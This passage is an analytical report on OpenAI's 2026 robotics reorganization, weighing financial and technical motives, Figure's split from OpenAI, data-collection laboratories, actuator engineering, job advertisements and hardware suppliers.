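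Sora is the nearest precedent because OpenAI first paused it, then ended it as a product but kept researchers who had worked on it. OpenAI closed Sora soon after Simo's speech, and by 25 March Fortune was asking in a newsletter why the company had killed it. Built In says OpenAI wanted to focus on business customers, particularly in software development. Shao says it wanted Sora's computing resources for more central and potentially profitable work.

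Generating video takes a lot of computing power, and every clip a user requests adds to OpenAI's costs. OpenAI could therefore free up capacity by closing the app. It has not published how much it freed or exactly where that capacity went.

宋 writes that OpenAI shrank the Sora team. The team then joined the world-simulation program behind OpenAI Robotics, so some researchers have probably changed teams twice since March, first from video to robots and then to Chen's general research team.

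This precedent is reassuring for the researchers but worrying for the hardware engineers, because the robot corresponds to the closed app. A company can stop building its own robots and still study how its models control other companies' robots.

OpenAI had less to gain immediately from ending the robotics team than from ending Sora, because Sora's users consumed computing power with their requests, while the robotics team had no product to switch off. OpenAI also moved the robot hardware engineers into a division that ships products, which would be an odd choice if it had already decided to stop making hardware. But the division may only have been a convenient place for them while the company decided what to do with them.

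### The robot company that Altman considered

Altman considered spinning out robotics and consumer hardware in late 2025, according to MT Newswires' *OpenAI Discussed Spinoff of Robotics, Consumer-Hardware Divisions* (2026), a summary of the Wall Street Journal's report. The model was Alphabet, the holding company Google created in 2015 to separate its search business from its other ventures. Some employees already described the two divisions as separate startups within the firm.

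OpenAI dropped the spin-off plan because of how it would have had to account for the new companies. It would have had to include a robot company's losses in its own results for as long as it controlled that company, for example by holding most of the votes. According to City AM's *OpenAI listing plans hit as Altman scraps robotics spin-off idea*, this requirement took away the main benefit of the breakup.

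A spin-out could still have helped the robot engineers. A separate company can sell shares to investors who will accept years of losses to own part of a robot business. Money was available, since the robot maker NEURA announced funding of up to $1.4 billion between Altman's post in May and the November reorganization, according to 宋. A separate company could also have paid its engineers in shares whose value depended on the robot, and ordered parts without first persuading the people who run ChatGPT.

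The engineers are still inside OpenAI, so they can draw on its more than $100 billion in cash and do not have to negotiate for access to its models. But they have to compete for that money with data centers, chips and products that already have customers. Investors who want to back OpenAI's robots have to buy a share of the whole company, at a price that depends mostly on ChatGPT and sales to businesses.

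The planned listing makes this competition harder. Investors will look closely at the quarters just before and after it, when a robot program would add costs but no revenue. An executive who believes in the humanoid might still put off a large order of motors until after the listing. The most believable version of the retreat is a few such delays, which could slow the robot by a year or more without anyone deciding to cancel it.

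The shelved plan also shows that the cost of robotics worried Altman before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the financial motive is older than the technical one the company gave in November. But Altman wanted to give the divisions "more room to grow without weighing down the core business", according to the Journal's post about the story, which SQ Magazine reproduces.

The Journal's source says OpenAI could return to the idea. The November move makes that harder for robotics, because a new robot company would need to get some of the researchers back from Chen or sign a contract to use OpenAI's models. Selling only the hardware work to another manufacturer would be easier.

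### The empty booth and other replies

OpenAI's empty booth at the CoRL conference is weak evidence of cost cutting. People on X also noticed the company's absence, according to 钟. Companies use booths at academic conferences mainly to meet researchers they might hire. OpenAI had probably already paid for the space, so staying away saved little more than travel and a few days of staff time.

A simpler explanation is that the team that registered no longer existed and nobody took over its plans. This suggests that the reorganization was abrupt and that OpenAI did not much mind missing a chance to recruit roboticists, since Chen could have sent a few people to Austin cheaply.

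The points against this view are stronger. Reports of the reorganization describe reassignments and mention no layoffs. OpenAI was still advertising robot jobs afterward, and as recently as September it had offered base salaries of up to $500,000 for some of them, according to 凤凰网. The move therefore saved little on salaries at first, unless people left and OpenAI did not replace them.

OpenAI is also burning 80% more cash than it forecast, so it isn't cutting costs across the board, though it may still cut projects that don't help it sell AI models. Rising costs elsewhere can make a small team more vulnerable, because managers can reassign a few dozen engineers faster than they can get out of a computing contract.

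The technical and financial reasons can both be true. If OpenAI was training a separate model for robots and found that Astra did the job better, it could drop the separate model, save the computing power and make faster progress. Moving the researchers would then make sense even for a company with no money problems, though financial pressure may have led OpenAI to act sooner.

The two accounts differ mainly over the robot hardware, since Astra's success does not explain the hardware half of the move. A wish to look disciplined before going public would explain it fairly well, but other motives are possible. Nothing published so far shows OpenAI canceling a robot or cutting its budget. The financial evidence makes a hardware delay likely enough to watch for, but it is much weaker evidence that OpenAI has abandoned the hardware.

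### Signs that would separate a retreat from a reorganization

Orders for parts would be among the clearest signs of whether OpenAI is retreating. In January 2026 it asked American manufacturers for proposals to supply components, including motors, for its robots, consumer devices and data centers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Seeks US Suppliers for Planned Robotics, AI Device Push* (2026). It did not say how much it would spend or when. A contract for robot motors or an agreement with a factory would be hard to reconcile with a retreat, because OpenAI would be committing money to machines, but a contract for motors for the consumer device would not be evidence against one.

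If OpenAI opens the second data-collection laboratory it was planning in Richmond, California, it is still paying for robot work on a large scale. Closing the first laboratory would be more ambiguous, since Astra may have reduced the need for recordings, and OpenAI could close it for technical reasons while continuing to build robots.

New job advertisements would be more informative than old ones still online. Openings for people who manage suppliers, test finished machines or set up production would suggest that OpenAI was preparing to manufacture. If the hardware advertisements disappeared while those for work on AI models for robots remained, OpenAI would probably be moving toward supplying software to other robot makers. It would suggest the same if several senior hardware engineers left and were not replaced.

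The 2027 demonstration will be informative if OpenAI reveals who designed the robot. A robot designed by OpenAI would be evidence that the hardware work had survived. A bought robot running an OpenAI model would fulfill Altman's promise of a "cool demo" but not his promise of a humanoid. Better scores for Astra at controlling robots would not settle the matter, because OpenAI would want those whether or not it made the robots.

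The prospectus for OpenAI's listing may provide the best evidence. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must publish a prospectus describing its business, finances and main risks. If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027, investors will be able to see whether it presents robots as a planned product, with spending attached, or mentions them only as a long-term research aim.

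## The case that a robot's body and its model must be developed together

A robot's body limits what its model can do, and the model's failures show which parts of the body need work, so some robot makers think the same people should develop both. Since November 2026, OpenAI's researchers and hardware engineers have had to settle disagreements across two divisions, which could slow robot development even if the company keeps paying for hardware.

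### How a failed attempt improves a robot

Suppose a robot arm is learning to put bread in a toaster, one of the tasks in OpenAI's laboratory. The policy sets the movements, the arm carries them out, and the slice folds against the edge of the slot. Cameras record the scene, and sensors record the joints' positions and how hard the motors worked. Somebody then labels the attempt a failure, ideally with a cause, such as that the gripper squeezed too hard or the slot was out of the camera's view.

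Researchers add the recording to the training data, along with examples of a person steering the arm correctly, and retrain the model. If the arm squeezed too hard because the training data contained few soft objects, more examples will probably help. But if the fingertips have no pressure sensors, the model may be unable to detect soft bread before the gripper crushes it, in which case engineers have to change the hand.

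A new hand with pressure sensors makes the old recordings less useful, because they contain no pressure readings. The team has to record many tasks again or train the model to handle both kinds of data. Researchers therefore want a say in the hand's design before operators spend thousands of hours recording with it. Engineers also want to know which sensors improve the model before paying for them.

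OpenAI's job advertisements show that it was trying to work this way. In *Operations Manager, Data Acquisition*, posted in the summer of 2026, OpenAI wanted someone to pass on lessons from the laboratory floor to shape engineering and research decisions. The duties in *Operations Program Manager* included finding the root causes of recurring problems and introducing new hardware and sensors. 小波 (2026) read 27 of the company's robotics openings in September and concluded in *OpenAI 重新造机器人* that OpenAI wanted to improve the hardware and the model in the same cycle.

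OpenAI has not said who does each step since the reorganization. The team names suggest the following arrangement, with Applied under Brockman and research under Chen.

| Step | Probable division | What passes between the divisions |
|---|---|---|
| The robot attempts a task | Applied maintains the robot; research supplies the policy | Each new policy goes to Applied |
| Sensors record the attempt | Applied | Recordings go to research |
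| Staff label failures | Unknown | Both divisions need to agree on what counts as a failure |
| Researchers retrain the model | Research | The retrained model goes back to Applied |
| Engineers change the body | Applied | Research supplies evidence that the body was the limit |

Sending a recording from one division to another takes no time, but agreeing on how to respond to it might take longer. For example, a team that completes the cycle every two weeks gets 26 attempts a year to improve its robot. If meetings and approvals add a week to each cycle, it gets 17.

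The divisions may also have different priorities. Chen's researchers work on models that have to write code and answer questions, so a fix for one gripper may have to wait for the next big training run. Brockman's engineers may prefer a cheap hand that a factory can assemble easily, even if researchers would like more sensors. In a single robotics team, one manager could weigh the extra sensors against their cost.

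### Why Figure stopped using OpenAI's models

OpenAI's partnership with Figure also separated work on a robot's model from work on its body. Figure announced the partnership and $675 million in venture funding on 29 February 2024 (O'Brien, *OpenAI wants to implant its ChatGPT-style tech into humanoid robots*, 2024).

Thirteen days after the partnership agreement, Figure showed its Figure 01 robot talking fluently and handling objects with the help of an OpenAI model, according to 钛媒体's *OpenAI 曾说只做大脑，如今招了 27 个制造身体的员工*, an October 2026 commentary. That was too little time to design a model around a body, so the companies had either started earlier or connected an existing model to Figure's own control software. In August 2024, the next robot, Figure 02, used OpenAI's models to converse and to interpret what it saw.

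Brett Adcock, Figure's founder and chief executive, ended the company's partnership with OpenAI on 4 February 2025. Figure would stop using OpenAI's models for vision and speech and build its own, according to The Decoder's *Robotics startup Figure AI drops OpenAI partnership* (2025). "We can't outsource AI for the same reason we can't outsource our hardware," Adcock told TechCrunch. He said that a company has to build its own AI for its robots to work at scale in the real world.

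He also argued that language models were getting smarter but becoming a commodity that buyers could get from many suppliers on similar terms. If so, Figure had little reason to depend on OpenAI in particular, however well the two companies worked together.

Figure announced its own model, Helix, within weeks. Helix is a vision-language-action model, trained on robot data to turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. Figure's *Helix* describes it as the first such model to control a humanoid's entire upper body at a high rate, including the wrists, torso, head and individual fingers. Figure also ran it on two robots at once, and they worked together on a task with objects neither had encountered before.

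Helix divides the work between two models that run at different speeds. According to The Decoder, a model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, interprets speech and images seven to nine times a second. A second model, with 80 million parameters, turns the first one's output into movements 200 times a second. The smaller model therefore adjusts the robot's movements 22 to 29 times for each update from the larger one. In the toaster example, the larger model would recognize the bread and the slot, and the smaller one would correct the fingers as the slice began to slip. Together they control 35 degrees of freedom, or independent ways the robot can move.

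Adcock's argument is strongest for the model that steers the fingers. That model has to suit particular motors and joints, so its developers need constant access to the hardware. The model that recognizes bread could probably move to another company's robot with few changes. OpenAI had supplied vision and speech, which are closer to the slow half of Helix. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI's model never controlled Figure's fingers directly, so the breakup is poor evidence that an outside model can't control them.

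Figure has since gone further in making its own parts. It builds its batteries and actuators in-house and runs Helix on the robot itself, according to Sacra's investor report *Hardware-Coupled AI for Humanoids*. Sacra calls this a bet that the winning humanoid will have an AI model built around its body. Figure hopes the approach will make its robots more reliable and lower the cost of each one it deploys.

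The results look promising, though most of the evidence comes from Figure. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) describes a system the company presented in October 2026 that applies learned skills to unfamiliar homes and objects. Investors last valued Figure at $39 billion, but Adcock's claims have come under fresh scrutiny, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). Nobody has compared Figure's robots with the same robots running OpenAI's newer models, so it is unclear how much of the progress came from developing the robot and its model in one company.

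Adcock sharpened his criticism of OpenAI in March 2026. According to 钛媒体, he said that the company could not maintain the daily and weekly presence that physical hardware requires and preferred to use simulation. The commentary adds that an organization without robots will tend to overrate simulation because that is what it has. Adcock is a competitor and former partner of OpenAI, so his account of its habits deserves some caution. But the same incentive could affect Chen's researchers if they no longer work beside the robots.

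However, the comparison with Figure probably overstates the risk to OpenAI. Figure and OpenAI were separate companies with separate investors, and each had reasons to keep its best work from the other. Chen's and Brockman's staff work for the same company, so they can share recordings, designs and unreleased models without negotiating a contract. They can also work in the same room if their managers want them to.

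### What robots learn on a factory floor

According to O'Shei, robots working in factories also produce the site-specific data that MIT's Russ Tedrake described to Fortune. The internet has many pictures of metal brackets, for example, but no record of how one factory's oily brackets slip in a particular gripper or jam in the bottom of a particular bin.

Google DeepMind's experiment with Mercedes suggests how much such data matters. On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind described tests of Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, at Mercedes plants in Germany and Hungary. The robot took metal brackets from a bin and placed them in containers in the order production required. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网.

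As in Helix, two models split the work. Gemini Robotics ER tracked the production process and estimated the task's progress, while Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google had trained on robot movements, controlled the arms and hands. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that Apollo 2 improved markedly after several weeks of additional training and its performance fell only slightly when it moved to the Mercedes line.

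This result gives some support to both sides. The robot needed weeks of training before it worked well, which supports Tedrake's view. But the small drop on the Mercedes line suggests that much of what it needed was not specific to the site, and Google and Apptronik did the work as two separate companies. The test was also a narrow proof of concept, with no published figures for breakdowns over months of work or for the cost per part sorted.

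A better body can also produce better data. 钛媒体 suggests that OpenAI's robots may be as much data-collection tools as products. A motor that delivers more force for its size lets a robot handle objects more as a person would, so each recording contains more useful information. If so, Brockman's engineers would be making equipment for Chen's researchers, which is an awkward job for a division that mainly ships products.

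### OpenAI's data-collection laboratories

OpenAI already combines work on robot bodies and models at its San Francisco robot laboratory. In January 2026 it shared a building with the company's finance team, according to extracts from Business Insider's report in Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's renewed push into robotics*. 钛媒体 writes that the workforce grew from about 100 to more than four times that number. This seems to be a misreading, since the other summaries give 100 as the size after the growth.

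The operators use GELLO controllers, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced in 2023. 钛媒体 reports that each one costs less than $300, so OpenAI can add controllers cheaply. Most of the expense is probably in the robot arms, staff and maintenance.

In January the laboratory was still a side project. TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026) reports that one person familiar with OpenAI's strategy said none of its hardware projects belonged to the company's core mission. By November the spokesperson was calling robotics a core part of the long-term vision. The two descriptions may be compatible, since a company can consider robots important in the long run without prioritizing them now.

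OpenAI appears to have leased space for its planned second laboratory. It told employees in December 2025 that the laboratory would open in Richmond, across the bay from San Francisco, and its contracting agency advertised for a "robotics operator" there. The local news site Grandview Independent found a lease in county property records, recorded on 9 March 2026, that gave OpenAI space in a 202,371-square-foot warehouse at the Port of Richmond. The lease does not mention robots, but the job advertisement suggests that the space is probably for the laboratory.

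Richmond's mayor, Eduardo Martinez, told Richmondside in April that the site would run around the clock and bring 730 jobs, though he did not know how many would be new hires. He had seen no timeline for the move. The port director, Charles Gerard, understood that OpenAI would use the site for "operational software and hardware development and testing" and not as a data center. OpenAI did not answer Richmondside's questions.

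Gerard's description conflicts with a more dramatic theory in the October commentary. 钛媒体 infers from the building's electrical capacity, more than 14,000 amps, that OpenAI will combine robot test benches with a cluster of AI chips. But the previous tenant, Moxion Power, made portable batteries, so the heavy wiring may reflect Moxion's needs more than OpenAI's.

If Gerard is right, where OpenAI's robotics staff work could matter more than whom they report to. OpenAI could put data collectors, test robots and hardware engineers in one building, with researchers visiting from San Francisco. An engineer who saw a robot fail could then try a different fingertip the same day.

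OpenAI was still expanding its robot data collection in the summer. It wanted its operations manager to extend the work across several sites, with a services company supplying much of the workforce. The program manager would measure how long each recording took, how often stations broke down and how good the data was. Factories track similar figures, so OpenAI evidently expected to produce robot data in bulk.

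It is unclear what has happened to the laboratories since the reorganization, and OpenAI has not said which division runs them. The Applied organization seems slightly more likely to handle their daily operations, because that work includes maintaining a fleet of robots, managing suppliers and supervising operators. Chen's researchers presumably choose much of what the operators record, since they train the models. The manager's job was to align research, engineering and operations, so whoever holds it now probably answers to people in both divisions.

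The laboratories may also have a new purpose. 凤凰网 suggests that OpenAI could use its existing data collection and hardware to test how well general-purpose models perform on real robots. Testing still requires robots and staff to reset the task after each attempt, but fewer people to steer the arms. OpenAI could therefore employ fewer operators and keep the laboratories open.

### When separate divisions would be good enough

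The main reply to Adcock is that general-purpose models may need very little robot data. If so, engineers would have fewer recordings to collect and would lose less data when they change the robot's body. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, with impressive results after five iterations.

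According to 凤凰网, Nvidia reported that GR00T 2, a robot model it released in November, succeeded 40% of the time on 50 tasks it had not been trained to do on the test robot. Researchers then added five demonstrations of each task, less than three minutes of robot data per task, and trained the model for about half an hour on a single graphics card. The success rate rose to 95%. At that recording speed, operators could demonstrate all 50 tasks again in under two and a half hours, and replacing a hand would no longer require months of data collection.

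But the robot still needed those few minutes of data, and GR00T 2 is a specialized robot model, so the result doesn't show that Astra would adapt as quickly. Some tasks are also harder to learn from a few examples. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in November that the best general models understand and plan well but often get stuck in the last few millimeters when fitting parts together. Nvidia used reinforcement learning on real robots to train them to plug in cables and chargers, and they then succeeded in 94% and 96% of attempts.

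Some companies also make progress without building robots, so their models have to work on bodies they did not design. 钛媒体 reports that Skild, which sells AI for other companies' machines, reached annualized revenue of $100 million within ten months and has more than 60 paying customers, though the revenue figure is unaudited. Physical Intelligence, another developer of robot models, has no product on sale, but its π0.7 model succeeded about 85.6% of the time on some tasks, compared with 90.9% for professional robot operators.

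Skild then bought the robotics division of Zebra Technologies in April 2026, which gave it deployed machines and customers. Unitree started with robots and added models. It connects GPT-6 to its robots but still trains its own movement models, including one trained on about 2,500 hours of data from real machines. Both companies seem to think that a general model is useful and that access to working robots is still valuable.

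The reorganization would do serious damage only if most of the remaining failures involved touch, timing or force, where engineers can't easily tell a fault in the model from one in the body. Each hardware change would also have to make a lot of old data useless, and the two divisions would have to be slow to cooperate. Slow cooperation is plausible in a company with many more urgent products, but far from certain.

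The reorganization would be harmless only if a new version of Astra could control a new body after a few demonstrations, through a stable interface between the model and the low-level controller. Brockman's engineers could then improve the motors without Chen's researchers having to retrain anything. Most of the progress would also have to come from better general models, so that each release improved a robot even if nobody had recorded that robot's failures.

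Each set of conditions could hold for a different kind of robot. A wheeled cart that brings tools to an electrician needs to recognize people, follow instructions and avoid obstacles, but its model rarely has to judge how hard to squeeze. A humanoid that plugs in cables needs hands with touch sensors and a model that can use their data. If OpenAI starts with simple machines for data centers, it may not notice any problems from the split until it works seriously on the humanoid's hands.

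## What robot hardware OpenAI has been building

OpenAI has not shown a robot from its current program, but it has described much of the engineering in its job advertisements. In 2026 it recruited people to design motors, gears, sensors, circuit boards and control software, and to build equipment to test them.

A job ad shows what a company intends to do, but not what it has finished. OpenAI might want a gear designer because it has no gears yet, or because it has a working set and wants a better one. The listed duties help to tell the difference, since a company has little reason to write assembly instructions for a part that exists only as a sketch. But job ads are also meant to attract applicants, so a phrase such as "production readiness" may exaggerate how far the work has progressed.

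### How a joint actuator works

An electric motor has a fixed part, the stator, and a turning part, the rotor. The stator has coils of copper wire, and the rotor usually has permanent magnets. Current in the coils creates a magnetic field that pulls the magnets around. Small motors spin fast but with little turning force, or torque, so most robot joints have gears between the motor and the limb. The gears slow the rotation and multiply the torque. An encoder measures the joint's angle for the control software.

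The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe an OpenAI part. Suppose a robot holds a 5 kg box with its arm straight out, half a meter from the shoulder. Gravity pulls the box down with a force of 5 × 9.81, or about 49 newtons, so the shoulder needs about 24.5 newton-meters of torque to hold it up. A motor that produces 1 newton-meter needs gears to do this. With 30:1 gears, which turn the joint once for every 30 turns of the motor, and an efficiency of 85%, the motor delivers 1 × 30 × 0.85 = 25.5 newton-meters at the shoulder. That is barely enough to hold the box and leaves almost nothing for lifting it, and the calculation ignores the weight of the arm.

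The gears also make the arm harder to speed up or stop, because they increase the effect of the rotor's inertia, its resistance to changes in speed. This effect grows with the square of the gear ratio. With 30:1 gears, the rotor has to speed up 30 times as much as the joint, and the gears multiply its resistance by another 30, so its inertia at the joint is 900 times as large. If the rotor's own inertia is 0.0001 kg·m², the arm moves as though it had an extra 0.36 kg at the hand. With 100:1 gears and the same motor, the extra mass would be 4 kg.

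This matters when the arm hits something, because whatever it hits has to stop the spinning rotor as well as the arm. A joint is backdrivable if an outside force can turn it easily. Backdrivable joints are gentler in a collision, and their motor current gives a better estimate of how hard the hand is pressing. Lower gear ratios make a joint easier to backdrive but require stronger motors. With 10:1 gears, the shoulder in the example would need a motor that produces about 2.9 newton-meters, which would probably be larger and heavier. Running the old motor harder would help only briefly, because the heat in its coils rises roughly with the square of the torque.

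The best compromise differs from joint to joint. A finger needs a tiny motor, while an ankle has to survive repeated impacts. A company that buys actuators must choose among the combinations its suppliers sell, and an unnecessarily heavy shoulder puts more load on the waist and legs. Designing its own actuators lets a company choose the magnets, gears, cooling and sensors together for each joint, but it requires lengthy testing and expensive tools. A company that only wanted to demonstrate its AI model would therefore do better to buy a robot.

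OpenAI planned to design its own actuators. On 28 May 2026, three days before Altman's recruitment post, it advertised for an *Actuator Design Engineer* to lead the development of "custom electromechanical actuators". The engineer would balance torque density (the torque available from a given size or weight) against backdrivability, inertia, heat, reliability and cost. OpenAI offered base pay of $342,000 to $445,000 and preferred applicants with at least seven years of experience.

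### Motors, gears and test stands

OpenAI wanted several specialists for the actuators. OpenAI's job listing *Mechanical Design Engineer, Motor Design & Prototyping* describes an engineer who would design stators and rotors, including their stacks of thin steel sheets and the bobbins that hold the wire. The engineer would also make the fixtures for winding the coils and write instructions that let technicians reproduce a successful motor. The aim was "repeatable low-volume builds", so OpenAI either had motors worth making in small batches or expected to have them soon. It was not yet preparing a mass-production line. The engineer would also try new winding methods, which suggests that the design was still changing.

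A separate engineer would develop the gears, according to a job-board copy of OpenAI's *Actuator Gear Design Engineer* listing. The engineer would take them from the first layout to designs that suppliers could manufacture at scale, and applicants needed experience taking hardware from prototype to high-volume production. OpenAI was apparently already considering mass production, but it was still looking for someone to lead the gear design.

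The job board also lists an opening for an electromagnetic designer, who would take custom actuators from concept to production readiness. This kind of engineer arranges a motor's coils and magnets to get more torque with less heat. OpenAI was also advertising for a lead thermal simulation engineer in August. A company that bought finished actuators would have much less need for either specialist.

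OpenAI was also building test stands called dynamometers. A dynamometer holds an actuator in place while a second motor, the load motor, pushes against it. Instruments record the torque, speed, temperature and electric current. Engineers can then check whether a joint that should deliver 25.5 newton-meters does, and for how long before it overheats.

Durability tests are especially important for a robot with many joints. For example, if each actuator has a 1% chance of failing within a year, a robot with 30 of them has about a 26% chance of at least one failure. An actuator that seems reliable by itself may therefore be too unreliable for a humanoid.

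The mechanical engineer for the test stands would design frames, couplings and guards for tests of torque, heat, durability, backdriving and failure. OpenAI's *Mechanical Engineer, Dynamometer and Actuator Testing Infrastructure* also lists fixtures that allow quick changes between "actuator and motor variants", so OpenAI evidently expected to compare several designs. The electrical engineer would install the load motors' drives, the measuring instruments and the emergency stops, according to OpenAI's *Electrical Engineer, Actuator test infrastructure*. The engineer would also set standards for "a growing dyno lab", which suggests that part of the laboratory already existed.

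The test stands are better evidence of physical work than the design jobs, because they are of little use without actuators to test. But some of those actuators could have come from other companies, since OpenAI would want to measure suppliers' products before buying them or trying to improve on them.

The program manager in OpenAI's job ad *Technical Program Manager, Actuators* would coordinate all of this "from system goals through production readiness". The manager would also drive "scope lock", when a team stops adding requirements, and plan tests beginning with early prototypes. OpenAI was still advertising the job in late October 2026, a few weeks before the reorganization, so it probably had not settled the actuator design by then.

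### Sensors, circuit boards and control software

OpenAI worked on sensors for perceiving the robot's surroundings and for touch. The person in its *Technical Program Manager, Sensors* role would oversee cameras, microphones, radar, proximity sensors, motion sensors and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Manufacturers already sell all of these, so much of the job is fitting them into a robot and making sure they still work when it vibrates. The manager would also handle production releases, the formal approval of designs for manufacture.

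The touch sensors were probably at an earlier stage. In an advertisement dated 5 August, OpenAI (2026) sought a mechanical engineer to design and prototype "novel tactile, proprioceptive and force sensor solutions". Proprioceptive sensors measure the position and movement of the robot's joints. OpenAI seems to have concluded that the touch sensors on sale were not good enough. According to the job-board summary, the engineer would take the mechanical parts from prototype to early production.

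OpenAI's choice of sensors suggests a mobile robot. Lidar and radar are useful on a machine that moves around a work site, but much less so on an arm bolted to a table, and OpenAI preferred sensor managers with experience of mobile robots. OpenAI also advertised for a designer of soft goods, the flexible parts of a robot, which might include padding or an outer covering. These would suit either a humanoid or a wheeled robot with arms. The word "humanoid" does not appear in the advertisements for actuator design, motor design, sensor management or control software.

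OpenAI was most open about how early the work was when it described the electronics job. "Many of the systems we build are still being defined," it wrote in *Electrical Engineer, Robotics*. The engineer would design compact circuit boards for sensing, communication, power and the actuators, then test them in complete robotic systems. Such a board can go through several versions before engineers settle the shape of the limb around it, so the job fits a program whose basic layout was still undecided.

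Firmware is the software that runs on small chips on these boards, for instance to read an encoder and adjust the current in a motor. OpenAI offered $380,000 to $445,000 for this work in its job listing *Firmware Engineer, Robotics*, compared with $225,000 to $318,000 for motor design. The difference may reflect competition for programmers more than OpenAI's priorities.

The control software engineer had the broadest technical job, with pay of up to $460,000. OpenAI called the role "foundational" in its job listing, *Control Systems Software Engineer, Robotics*. The engineer would decide how to organize control, from single actuators up to the whole robot. The engineer would also tune physical robots, estimate their position and movement from sensor readings, and advise on mechanical and electrical design. OpenAI probably didn't have finished control software for a humanoid yet, since it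 still needed someone to create this structure.

The same engineer would work with machine learning staff to run reinforcement learning models on the robots. Since November, this may mean working across two divisions.

### The data stations and the first signs of a product

The hardware that OpenAI clearly had running was in its data laboratories. The company wanted an engineer to keep "a fleet of robotic workcells" running every day, according to OpenAI's *Field Engineer*. A workcell is a station with a robot, its controls and the objects it handles. OpenAI wrote that it had many workcells, in changing configurations, and could tolerate little downtime. The engineer would diagnose faults, look for recurring failures across the fleet and report them to the designers.

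Much of this equipment came from other manufacturers. The duties in OpenAI's *Robotics Software Engineer* job listing include finding and buying new hardware, connecting it to OpenAI's software and designing controls for robots of different shapes. Experience with off-the-shelf robots was an advantage. The laboratories are therefore evidence that OpenAI can operate many robots, but not that it can manufacture them.

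OpenAI's own hardware was in the prototyping laboratory, where the company wanted a technician to build small batches, make wire harnesses, modify robots after design changes, build test equipment and repair whatever broke during experiments. These are normal duties in a workshop where designs change often. The technician could spend months on single arms, hands or actuators, so the duties do not show that OpenAI had built a complete robot.

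Two other jobs went beyond research. The first was for a safety engineer, who would lead "the product safety strategy", analyze hazards and gather evidence for future certification, according to OpenAI's *Lead Safety Engineer, Robotics*. One of the standards OpenAI listed, ISO 10218, covers industrial robots. That fits Altman's plan to start with infrastructure and manufacturing, though the company also accepted experience with consumer products, cars and medical devices.

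The second opening, *Lead Industrial Designer, Robotics*, was for someone to decide how OpenAI's "robotic products" look and feel. The designer would also create digital surfaces precise enough for engineers to use in manufacturing. A laboratory robot doesn't need a consistent visual style, so this opening is good evidence that OpenAI wanted people outside the company to see its robots, and probably to buy them.

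OpenAI seems to have been planning for products while many of the parts were still prototypes. Neither job shows that a product was close. OpenAI wanted its safety engineer involved from the earliest stages, but safety engineers usually try to join a project early, when moving a motor or adding a brake is still cheap. The certification was still to come.

### How the number of openings changed

OpenAI's return to hardware first became visible in an earlier group of job advertisements. The Decoder's *OpenAI takes another shot at building robots* noted at the time that the advertisements showed the company was returning to more than robotics research. Several outlets counted the openings during 2026. humanoid.guide's *OpenAI robotics hiring expands, raising stakes for humanoids* repeated a count from Startup Fortune, and OpenAI's own careers page provides one for mid-August.

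| Time in 2026 | Openings | Who counted | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 11 | Business Insider, via 凤凰网 | Robotics-related jobs |
| 31 May | 19 | 宋 | Jobs released with Altman's post |
| June | 11 | Startup Fortune, via humanoid.guide | Robotics jobs in San Francisco |
| Mid-August | 23 | OpenAI's careers page | Search results, including a job for a lawyer |
| Early September | 19 | Forbes, via humanoid.guide | Robotics jobs in San Francisco |
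| September | 27 | Business Insider, via 凤凰网 | Robotics-related jobs |
| Mid-November | 15 | David Schnurr, via 钟 | Jobs that Schnurr counted as robotics |

These numbers do not form a reliable trend because the people who collected them counted different things. The counts for May and June differ by eight, as do the two for September. Business Insider's counts, which rose from 11 to 27, are the most useful comparison because the outlet presumably used the same method for both. An October commentary in 钛媒体 also gave 27, but that number may come from a September count, so it is weak evidence that hiring was still at its peak a month before the reorganization.

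The 23 robotics jobs in the August search results made up about 3% of OpenAI's 734 vacancies. Thirteen were for designing, building or testing robot hardware, making it safe or managing its parts. Four were mainly for data collection, five were for simulation, machine learning and related software, and one was for a commercial lawyer in the legal department.

By mid-November, robotics made up less than 2% of all openings. The number of robotics jobs fell from 27 to 15, and OpenAI may have canceled some of them or filled them, in which case the hardware team would have grown. Schnurr may also have left out jobs that Business Insider included.

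宋 reported on 15 November that, after the reorganization, OpenAI was still advertising robotics jobs paying up to $485,000, including some hardware roles.

The team names in the advertisements predate Fortune's report of the move, so they cannot show who runs the work now. In late October, OpenAI still listed the motor designer, actuator program manager, field engineer and safety engineer under "Robotics". The May advertisement for the actuator designer, as it appeared on an investor's job board, put the position in the Research department. If that label was accurate, the November move took actuator design out of research and into Brockman's organization, which is a bigger change for the engineers than a new team name. New advertisements listing the same jobs under Applied would help to confirm it.

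### Parts, magnets and American suppliers

Actuators would probably be the largest expense in an OpenAI humanoid. They make up 40% to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. Sensors account for another 10% to 20%, computing for 10% to 15%, and the structure and batteries for 5% to 10% each. Making the actuators 25% cheaper would therefore cut the total cost of parts by 10% to 15%. That potential saving is another reason for OpenAI to design its own actuators, if it expects to make enough robots to recover the design cost.

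A company that designs its own robot still depends on suppliers. According to humanoid.guide, few companies make some of the precision parts, such as harmonic drives and roller screws, and China does much of the processing for rare-earth magnets. A harmonic drive uses a flexible toothed ring to fit a high gear ratio into a small space. A roller screw turns a motor's rotation into a straight push. Rare-earth magnets are strong for their size, so a motor without them usually has to be larger to produce the same torque.

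OpenAI was looking for American suppliers before most of these job advertisements appeared. In October 2025, it wrote to the White House science office that it planned partnerships and investments in American manufacturing for its "AI robotics and devices" (OpenAI, 2025). On 15 January 2026, it published *Strengthening the US AI supply chain through domestic manufacturing* (OpenAI, 2026), which invited manufacturers to apply.

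OpenAI's *Request for Proposals (RFP) U.S. Hardware Manufacturing* (2026) has more detail than the press coverage. For robots, it lists actuators, bearings, harmonic drives, gearboxes, motors, permanent magnets and power electronics, which are almost all the parts needed to build a robot joint. OpenAI also wanted final assembly for its consumer devices, but the robot section covers only parts, so in January the company apparently was not yet looking for a factory to assemble whole robots.

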